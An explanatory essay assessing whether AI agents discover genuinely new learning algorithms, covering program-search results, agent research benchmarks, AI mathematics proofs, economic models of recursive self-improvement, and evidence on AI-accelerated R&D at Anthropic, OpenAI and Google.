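The same approach improved a second method, which builds a collection of strategies by training each new one to beat a chosen mixture of the earlier ones. A simplified version of the improved method compares each strategy with the plain average of the collection instead of with the current mixture. It was among the top three methods on all 18 games. Its main geometric step was already known in evolutionary game theory.

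### Banning the textbook methods

Forbidding familiar answers is one way to push a language model away from them. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* describes a search that looked for complete update rules but banned temporal-difference learning and other methods based on estimates of future reward. GPT-5.2 wrote the better candidates, and Claude 4.5 Opus produced nothing competitive. The search trained agents 25 times with each candidate, on five tasks with five random seeds each, so one generation took about 30 hours on four GPUs.

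The best rule, CG-FPD, learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, uses it to plan a few steps ahead, and trains the agent to imitate the plans. The second-best also plans with a learned model, but adjusts the agent by calculating gradients through the predicted steps. These are some of CG-FPD's scores, where higher is better:

| Task | CG-FPD | Best of four standard methods |
|---|---|---|
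| Swimmer | 248 | 95 |
| Mountain Car | −106 | −128 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,408 | 4,989 |
| Walker2d | 1,604 | 4,595 |

The search did not use Swimmer or Walker2d, so the gain on Swimmer is not just overfitting to the search tasks. However, the scores reflect peak performance in each training run, and performance with the evolved rules often declined afterwards.

The ban did not obviously hold the search back. When the researchers added one of the forbidden reward estimates to CG-FPD, its best scores fell on all three tasks they reported, although its results became more consistent.

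The ban led the search to a different family of known methods. People had for years used learned models for planning and trained agents to imitate planners. The study concludes that the rules are new recombinations of existing mechanisms, not fundamentally new forms of update.

### Variations, combinations and principles

| Result | Most distinctive part | Kind of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| DiscoPOP | A blend of losses that depends on the model's preferences | New combination |
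| VM-AV-GRPO | Separate statistics for well-formatted answers | Variation |
| The agent's version of Muon | Normalization before Muon's adjustment | Variation |
| RS-MR | Normalization plus block-by-block adjustment | New combination |
| WOP-CFR | A long delay before averaging, with two known techniques | New combination |
| CG-FPD | Imitation of short plans, without reward estimates | New combination |

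The line between a combination and a principle is blurry. Backpropagation combines gradient descent with the chain rule from calculus, both of which were already at least decades old. It counts as a principle because it let people train networks they could not train before. None of the six results in the table has done anything like that, though most are too recent for others to have built on them.

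The boldest claim of this period concerned network designs rather than learning rules. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Yixiu Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that its system, ASI-ARCH, ran 1,773 experiments and found 106 state-of-the-art designs for linear attention, which relates tokens to each other with less computation than the standard attention in transformers. The number of designs is weak evidence of a breakthrough because, in a noisy test, about half of all candidates that are exactly as good as the baseline will score above it. The size of the gains in fresh, larger tests matters much more. All of these designs are also trained with an existing learning algorithm.

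### What agents do when they can change anything

Published discoveries are selected successes, so we can learn little from them about how often agents fail. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten research codebases, each with a different kind of training algorithm. An agent had four hours on one GPU to improve each algorithm, guided by a quick test. The researchers then ran its code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the result with a test the agent could not run.

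On the study's scale, the original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. The average was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best with 0.250, followed by the strongest version of GPT-5.6 with 0.191 and Kimi K3 with 0.174. In 43% of attempts, the agent made the algorithm worse or produced no usable model. Newer models have appeared since the study came out in August 2026, so current agents may do better.

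The scale makes the agents look weaker than they are, because a perfect result is often impossible. On one task, a perfect result would require a model of only 1.5 billion parameters to solve every problem in a hard programming benchmark. The study also has no human scores for comparison.

In 141 of 263 submissions, the agents changed only things such as training length, settings or which saved model to keep. In the other 122, they changed the loss, the update rule, the training data or the source of feedback. These submissions averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Agents set to the highest reasoning effort made such changes in 64% of submissions, compared with 8% at the lowest. Chi and colleagues caution that stronger systems also make these changes more often, so the changes may not explain the whole difference in averages.

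Some of the largest gains came from replacing the original method with a better-known one. In one task, the original code used reinforcement learning to train a model to solve puzzles, and the model solved 17% of them. Several agents reached 100% by instead generating puzzles, computing the best moves and training the model to copy them. This was good engineering, but it did not improve reinforcement learning, and it works only where a program can find the best moves. Without this task, Opus 5's average would fall from 0.250 to about 0.205.

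In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how far agents' designs differ from human ones. They collected 327 entries from the research literature on six tasks, such as identifying birds in photographs and forecasting the weather. For each task, they divided the human methods into modules and listed the options people had used for each module. They then described the agents' methods in the same terms.

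About 45% of the agents' methods matched a human method in every module, and another 28% differed in only one. Only 3.2% did not fit the human framework at all, and none of those ranked in the top quarter for its task. Agents equalled or beat the best human result in 10 of 72 configurations. In each of those ten, the best method combined the predictions of several models, a standard way to improve accuracy.

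These figures probably understate novelty. If an agent invented a new option for an existing module, Yang and colleagues added the option to the framework and counted the method as inside it. A new optimizer could therefore be a major discovery and still count as one changed module. The study also doesn't compare the agents' methods with those in new human papers, most of which would presumably also differ from earlier ones in only a module or two.

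The agents rarely looked for ideas beyond what they already knew. They searched online for existing methods for their task in only 2 of the 60 configurations with internet access. Each configuration also had just ten attempts and one older GPU, which favours safe choices.

### Why mathematics looks different

Language models have produced results in mathematics that are much harder to dismiss as recombination. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes an AI-generated proof that multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*^2.25 operations and no fewer, an answer that no training text could have contained. Human researchers had reached about *n*^2.37 after decades of work, and many expected the answer to be *n*².

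The AI model Fable also helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns maps made of polynomials, such as the one that turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*², *y*). This map changes no areas, and another polynomial map, (*x* − *y*², *y*), reverses it. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map scales areas or volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map always reverses it. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao (2026) notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

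These results show that language models can produce more than what people have already written. They also show that a model can guide a search well enough to find something very rare in a huge space, which is where blind program search failed. They don't prove that the models invent principles, because a new result can come from a new arrangement of known techniques.

The difference between the two fields may partly reflect the age of the models. AlphaEvolve found VAD-CFR with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, and the search that banned textbook methods used GPT-5.2. Stronger models might also find better learning algorithms.

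The more lasting difference is in how results are checked. To verify a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a computer only has to confirm that the scaling factor is constant and that two different inputs give the same output, no matter how many failed attempts came first. With learning algorithms, every extra candidate makes the winner's curse worse. Checking the winner means training models, and the result holds only for the tasks, sizes and baselines tested.

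The search for VAD-CFR had the most exact scoring of the cases here. Its programs involved no randomness, and a computer calculated their exploitability by going through every possible course of play. This removed luck from the scores and probably helps explain why the gains were so large and clear. Exact scoring did not prevent overfitting, because the programs were scored on only four games. Nobody has proved that WOP-CFR always converges to a good strategy, whereas the matrix multiplication theorem covers matrices of every size.

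## What does this record imply for recursive self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, which then make further improvements faster. The history of program search seems to count against it. If decades of automated search mostly rediscovered or refined known methods, AI systems that take over AI research might do the same, and progress might stall. The argument depends on three claims:

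- Automated search has rarely found important new learning algorithms.
- AI systems that do research will run into the same limits as those searches.
- AI progress depends on finding important new learning algorithms.

The record supports the claim about past searches. The other two claims are much more doubtful, and people were already arguing about versions of them long before language models existed.

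### Eurisko in the Yudkowsky–Hanson debate

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this idea on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchange. Yudkowsky thought a single system might improve itself very quickly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, with many people inventing technologies that build on each other.

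Lenat's Eurisko was a natural test case because it could edit the heuristics it used to find new heuristics. A post titled *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* quotes Yudkowsky's view that it was perhaps "the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built". Yet Eurisko never achieved runaway self-improvement. Yudkowsky attributed this to a lack of insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search space. Hanson defended Lenat's conclusion that programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Lenat acted on this conclusion by spending decades entering common-sense knowledge into a system called Cyc.

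Language models now have far more knowledge than Lenat's team could have typed in, and they edit programs much better than Eurisko did. This fits Hanson's explanation, but also Yudkowsky's, since a good prior over programs is close to what he meant by insight. Eurisko was weak evidence for either explanation. It was one program, Lenat removed its bad rules every morning, and nobody else could inspect the code.

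In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed a more systematic approach centered on the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much a system gains by using its abilities to improve them. He wanted each side to write down its expected return curve so that historical evidence could refute it. An economist replied in a 2013 Econlib post that self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually level off, and that even very intelligent people who study intelligence don't get smarter. Forecasters have since written down the curves, but the data don't yet show which is right.

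### Returns to research effort

Most of these forecasts adapt a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. For AI research, it can be written as

rate of improvement in *A* = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

where *A* is software efficiency (how much a system can do with a given amount of computation), *R* is research effort and δ is a constant. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. If β is above 0, each further percentage gain is harder to find.

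The important quantity is the returns to research effort, *r* = λ/β. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as efficient.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. Suppose also that these researchers never duplicate work or wait for experiments, and that the first doubling takes 12 months.

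| *r* | Work needed for each doubling, relative to the one before | Months for the first four doublings | Efficiency after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 4 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 8 times |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 68 times |

When *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work as the last but has only twice as many researchers, so it takes twice as long. When *r* is 1, the work and the workforce grow at the same rate, so each doubling takes the same time. When *r* is 2, the workforce grows faster than the work, so each doubling is quicker than the last. Low returns would therefore slow progress but not stop it.

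With an *r* of 2, the doubling times add up to 41 months, after which the model predicts infinite efficiency. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains why this would not happen even if the returns stayed that high. AI systems improve in rounds of designing, training and testing, which take time. If each round takes at least a week, only a limited number fit into 41 months. Each adds a finite amount, so efficiency would stay finite, though growth could still be faster than exponential. Ord also points out that these models describe more AI labour rather than smarter AI.

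### The case for a software intelligence explosion

A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress that needs no additional hardware. The research organisation Forethought has made the most detailed case for one. Once AI systems can do all AI research, a company can run many copies of them. If *r* is above 1, each round of software improvements then adds enough research capacity to make the next round come faster. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* presents a model that also includes the initial speed-up, the diminishing returns to adding more researchers at once, and how far software is from its ultimate limits.

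The case depends heavily on *r*. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collected published estimates, including an earlier Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, a study of chess programs by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025):

| Estimate | Central value of *r* | Range | Area |
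|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | None given | 1–4 | Several areas of software |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models |

Most central values are above 1, but the data are poor. Ho and Whitfill measured effort in language modelling by counting published papers on it. This leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in transformers, which came from computer vision. They also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant. The Jones model was made for economies whose inputs grow by a few percent a year. Applied to a sudden, large increase in the number of AI researchers, it predicts almost instant progress, although even an infinite number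 of excellent researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

### Do experiments limit the feedback?

Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers the need for experiments the best objection to his own view. If researchers must test ideas by training models, and the number of chips is fixed, extra AI researchers will eventually have nothing to run their tests on. How soon this happens depends on how well thinking can replace computation. Davidson used estimates of how well labour replaces capital in the wider economy to calculate the maximum speed-up from unlimited AI labour. His results ranged from 2 to about 100 times today's pace, and a figure for American manufacturing gave about 6.

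Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this directly for AI research. They used 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how much more computation the companies used per employee as it became cheaper relative to salaries. This relationship is called the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, labour can largely make up for a lack of computation, but if it is below 1, a fixed supply of computation eventually holds back research.

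Whitfill and Wu's basic model gave an estimate of 2.58, which would leave room for an explosion. But experiments may need to grow along with the largest models. When they counted how many nearly full-size experiments a company could afford, the estimate fell to about zero, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then be possible only if ideas became so much easier to find as software improved that human researchers alone could set one off, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

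Neither result deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research computation for most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation. As they acknowledge, this implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed, which is a serious problem for a model meant to measure the effect of that number. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

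Ho and Whitfill considered a case between the two extremes, in which extra labour always helps but computation accounts for about two thirds of research. This cuts the effective value of *r* to a third, which for language models means a fall from 1.89 to 0.63, well below the threshold.

Davidson replies that more efficient algorithms let a fixed stock of chips run more experiments. He also argues that if progress needed nearly full-size experiments, it should have slowed over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. He adds that factory data show the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. He thinks a maximum speed-up below 10 is implausible, but bases this on reasoning and conversations with researchers rather than measurements. He gave a 10–40% chance that software alone would increase effective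 training computation 100,000-fold within a year, despite the bottleneck.

### Estimates from 2026

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked how much more productive AI research must become with each improvement in AI for progress to sustain itself. They measured capability with an index from Epoch AI, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7. Their answer was at least 15% more productive for each point.

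Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Models had risen 16 points since early 2025, when the measured benefit was close to zero, so the gain works out to about 9% per point. The survey figure is probably too high, which would put the true gain even further below the threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is rising.

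The threshold is uncertain. It is based on an estimate that software efficiency triples every year, which covers only the first stage of training. Another cited estimate, which covers every stage, is a tenfold improvement per year. With that figure and no other changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the 9% gain would exceed it.

Tadepalli objects to treating research as one kind of labour, because no number of first-year students could replace a leading researcher. In Tadepalli's model, AI must become more efficient at the research tasks it can already do and also learn to do new ones. Both are needed because people remain the bottleneck if AI only becomes more efficient, and the same chips are spread over more tasks if it only gains new abilities. Each kind of progress has its own version of *r*, and both must exceed 1. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for new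 abilities.

Both exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The model also leaves out the computation that experiments need, so 49% is too high if experiments are a serious bottleneck.

### What the search record adds to these models

The search record has direct evidence on whether thinking can replace experiments, and it favours Davidson's side of the dispute. AutoML-Zero needed a lot of computation, but later searches replaced most of the tests with knowledge. Goldie and colleagues' language model, for example, needed only tens of tests to produce good reinforcement learning rules.

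Large tests are harder to replace. Whitfill and Wu note that if experiments a thousandth of full size were just as informative, a company could run a thousand times as many. But this would be a one-time gain, and it would not remove the bottleneck unless small experiments kept getting more informative. In the optimizer benchmarks, Muon's lead over AdamW changed with model size and training length, which shows that small experiments are still far from being as informative as full-size ones. However, Kon and colleagues' agents wrote useful quick tests for processor designs, so AI systems may be able to improve the tests as well as the algorithms.

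A search can look exhausted when its returns per doubling of effort have fallen only moderately, so it is easy to misread as evidence for a low *r*. The AutoResearch-RL agent reduced its loss by 0.166 in its first 101 experiments and by only 0.073 in the next 2,046, a 46-fold drop in the gain per experiment. But *r* measures gains per doubling of effort, and the later experiments amount to only 4.4 doublings. The gain per doubling fell by a third, from about 0.025 to 0.017. These figures don't give a value for *r*, because the loss isn't a measure of software efficiency.

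A search can also run out of improvements on one version of a problem while another version still allows many. Gideoni and colleagues' programs, for example, were stuck on the uncertainty inequality until people rewrote the problem. An estimate of *r* from a field's whole history includes the effect of such changes of approach, so a machine that can't make them would have lower returns than the estimate suggests.

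People still choose the problems, write the scorers and interpret the results, so part of the research remains to be automated. Suppose that people have to do a tenth of the research tasks while AI does the rest with unlimited labour. In Tadepalli's model, research could speed up at most tenfold if progress on one task can't make up for a lack of progress on another. Under the model's central assumption, that it can partly do so, the limit is about 370-fold. The remaining human work could therefore severely limit the speedup or hardly matter for a long time, and the record of program search doesn't show which is more likely.

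Cunningham and colleagues describe how partial automation could produce a temporary "growth spurt". For example, if training has two necessary parts that use equal amounts of computation, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, training as a whole becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that part needed no computation at all, overall efficiency would only double. Program search works best where tests are quick and exact, so it would probably speed up some parts of AI development much more than others.

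### Are AI researchers like a blind search?

AutoML-Zero's failure to find a new learning algorithm is weak evidence about what AI research agents can do. These agents can to some extent read papers, investigate why an experiment failed and decide that they are working on the wrong problem, none of which is possible for a search that makes random edits. Peng and colleagues' agent, for example, measured where its bin-packing rule wasted space and then designed a rule to fix it. The AI proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4 also shows that models can get far beyond known results when they reason instead of only proposing edits.

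Agents do not always use these abilities, though. The agents in Yang and colleagues' study rarely looked up existing methods and mostly stayed close to human designs. Their limited budgets encouraged safe choices, but an AI research department's budget would be limited too.

How machines compare with human researchers on the same tests matters more than the machines' record alone, and none of the studies of program search makes this comparison properly. Most human papers also vary or combine known methods, and hundreds of optimizer papers have produced only a few methods that large laboratories use. People with this record still built today's AI, so a record of mostly small variations does not by itself show that machine researchers would stall.

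### Can small gains add up?

AI progress may not need new learning algorithms. Whitfill and Wu give the example of AlphaEvolve, which cut a language model's training time by 1% by speeding up existing calculations, without changing how the model learns. Seventy independent gains of 1% would double efficiency. Tripling it every year would take about 110 such gains a year, or roughly two a week, which might be possible for a large group of AI agents.

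However, gains overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined changes whose separate gains should have multiplied to a factor of 21.7, they got a factor of 7.9. If small gains overlapped to the same degree, tripling efficiency in a year would take about 165 of them. Some kinds of gain also have a limit. Cunningham and colleagues note that if low-level code already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, improving that code can yield at most a factor of two.

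Gundlach and colleagues attributed most past progress not to small gains but to the transformer and a better balance between model size and data. Neither was a new learning algorithm in the sense of a new rule for updating weights, and people still train transformers with backpropagation. The claim that AI progress depends on new learning algorithms therefore fits this period poorly.

Those two advances also became more valuable as computing budgets grew. A software intelligence explosion would have to happen without that growth, so AI researchers might need to find different kinds of improvements from those that mattered most in the past.

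## Is AI already speeding up the discovery of training methods?

AI development has accelerated at Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the most detailed published data, and AI assistance is probably a large part of the reason at Anthropic. The kind of improvement responsible is much less clear, because most of the measurements don't separate the effect of new learning algorithms from that of better data, quicker engineering, more careful tuning and more computing power.

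### Anthropic's pace

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks are those that software or a language model can grade.

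The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI capability index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the growth since then, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

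An index like this measures what models can do, so a new learning rule and a cleaner dataset could raise it by the same amount. In a separate investigation of the causes, METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. But AI can contribute by speeding up coding, without inventing new training methods. METR also reported that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this could change soon.

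Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That could include new training methods, but also computing budgets and data recipes.

People also made some of the advances. METR thinks that factors other than AI influenced the acceleration in late 2025. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that scored well above the earlier trend, it said that the gains it could identify came from human research without significant help from AI. Anthropic kept the details secret, so the gains may include a new training method, but not one that AI discovered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed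 by progress at the old rate. The newer internal models make a lasting acceleration more likely.

### Faster researchers or more experiments?

METR ruled out the computing power used to train models, but companies also use computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

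If AI doubles the work that researchers get done and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.46. If the company also doubles its experiment compute, the factor is 2. Labour accounts for 55% of that increase, and multiplying this by METR's 80% gives 44%. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand labour and compute together, and concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below half. One could reply that AI also deserves some credit for the extra experiments, since they were worth paying for only because researchers had become faster.

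In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster new methods must be arriving. Anthropic has used the term "compute multipliers" for improvements to algorithms and architectures that get more out of the same computation. Suppose these multipliers and growing training runs each used to contribute half of all progress. If training runs keep growing at their old rate, multipliers have to arrive three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Cotra allows a range of two to three times.

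Researchers would have to be faster still, because they also depend on experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and experiment compute stays on its old trend, finding multipliers three times as fast takes nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because each improvement is harder to find than the last. If experiment compute also tripled relative to its trend, as Tadepalli's argument implies it might, three times the labour would be enough.

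Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up, which weakly supports the estimate of ten. METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and found that it provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. Faster engineering also doesn't speed up overall progress by the same amount. *My picture of the present in AI* earlier estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only about 1.15 times as fast.

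Cotra's estimate comes closer to measuring new methods than the capability index does, but it also includes gains from better data and fixed bugs, because Cotra attributes to multipliers all progress that training compute does not explain.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI.

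In August 2026, Anthropic published a report that put the speed-up of its research from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic was less certain, giving a central estimate just below 2 and calling a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

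Anthropic then stated in an amended share-offering document, filed on 10 November, that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Cotra, by contrast, thinks METR's results show that the observed pace already qualifies. The threshold concerns the speed of progress and the role of AI, so a company could cross it through faster engineering without finding any new learning algorithms.

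### OpenAI's falling loss

OpenAI's evidence is narrower and in some ways more useful, because it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's record of log-perplexity, another name for the loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that this is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37%. GPT-4 reached about 0.91, or 40%. A later model reached about 0.76, or 47%, and began to produce major results in mathematics.

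In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new rate.

Several things could have caused this besides new algorithms:

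- OpenAI may have used much more computation. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the fall came from larger runs.
- The test text comes from OpenAI's own code. Training on more code, or better code, could lower the loss without any change to the learning algorithm.
- Part of the change may come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens, and that the test set is small. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though the blog's author doubts it.

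AI probably contributed. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that Codex, its coding agent, played a part in insights about pretraining. Such an insight could be a new optimizer, but it could equally be a better mix of data. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Pachocki expects the largest advances to come later. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

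Loss also misses a large part of recent progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve but cautioned that pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that an earlier acceleration in AI capabilities began around when companies started using reinforcement learning more heavily and letting models reason at length. Reinforcement learning is decades old, so much of this progress came from using a known kind of learning on a larger scale.

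### Better data or better models?

Researchers can separate some of these causes by changing one part of training at a time. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public model recipes and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. The recipes included the optimizer, the network design and the training settings. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because the loss would have depended on which dataset a model was trained on.

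Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Data accounted for about two thirds of the doublings in efficiency. The gain from recipes includes every change to settings and design, so new optimizers contributed only part of it.

These were small models, which may benefit more from clean data than large ones do. Patel and Han also point out that many changes to recipes were valuable because they made very large training runs possible, which a small test can't measure. Still, the experiment shows how much training can improve with little change to how a model learns. Improving data is also well suited to automation. Greenblatt observed that many past improvements to datasets were the kind AI researchers could find by training models on different versions and comparing the results.

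### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

AlphaEvolve is the clearest case of a program search that improved the training of the models it runs on, Google's Gemini models. Novikov and colleagues used it to speed up a low-level routine, called a kernel, that runs on the chip during Gemini's training. The kernel multiplies large matrices by dividing them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for choosing the size, scoring candidates on half of the matrix shapes that Google's users needed. The researchers tested the resulting rule on the other half.

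The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Using AlphaEvolve also reduced the work of optimizing the kernel from months to days. In separate projects, AlphaEvolve sped up an attention kernel by 32% and found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. None of these engineering gains changed Gemini's learning algorithm.

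The two kernel figures also show why such gains don't compound easily. If making a kernel 23% faster saves 1% of the training time, the kernel took up only about 5% of that time, so even reducing its running time to zero would save no more than that.

Gains compound only if each one helps find the next. Suppose that a 1% saving improves the next model enough to find another 0.5%, which leads to another 0.25%, and so on. The total never exceeds 2%. The process sustains itself only if each round finds at least as much as the one before, and the returns models are meant to estimate whether that happens. Google can use the saved computation to make a slightly better Gemini, and AlphaEvolve benefits from better models, but Novikov and colleagues described the gains as moderate and the feedback loop as taking months.

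### Speedruns and autoresearch

Public contests make it easier to see what kind of change caused each improvement. In the nanoGPT speedrun, which began in 2024, participants compete to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss in the least time on eight graphics processors. The code for each record is public. These are four of the early records, all set by people:

| Change | Minutes before | Minutes after | Kind of change |
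|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned learning rate, a known way to encode word positions | 45 | 31.4 | Settings and a known method |
| The Muon optimizer | 31.4 | 24.9 | New learning method |
| A newer version of the PyTorch software | 13.1 | 12.0 | Engineering |
| Faster attention code, longer stretches of text | 7.2 | 5.03 | Engineering and design |

Muon cut the time by 21%, less than the 30% from the earlier tuning and known method, but companies later used Muon in some of the largest open models. The immediate gain was therefore a poor guide to how important the discovery was, and a faster record doesn't necessarily mean that someone has found a new algorithm.

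Speedruns are now a natural test for AI agents, but the winning ideas may already be in the agents' training data. In 2025, Meta's Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark tested whether agents could reproduce records that people had already set, and the agents struggled even with detailed hints. Those agents used much weaker models than today's.

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, gives an agent more freedom. Like AutoResearch-RL, it judges each edit to a training script by a five-minute training run. Karpathy ran an agent this way on his own training code for about two days. The agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, and these also worked on a model with twice as many layers. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, an 11% reduction.

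Most of the changes that Karpathy described were to settings. The agent corrected AdamW's averaging rates, adjusted the schedule for weight decay and changed the starting weights. It also found that he had left out a multiplier in the attention calculation, and it added regularization, a standard protection against overfitting, to a part of the network that had none. These last two changes affect the code as well as its constants, but they repair or extend known techniques. None of the agent's 20 improvements is a new learning method, though finding them in code that an expert had already tuned by hand is clearly useful.

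### What faster progress says about new algorithms

Anthropic's index and OpenAI's loss could look the same if AI agents had made all tuning, data work and engineering much faster but invented nothing. The acceleration is therefore good evidence that AI helps with AI research, but weak evidence that it discovers learning algorithms. The public examples suggest ordinary improvements, since AlphaEvolve improved kernels and schedules, and autoresearch mostly improved settings.

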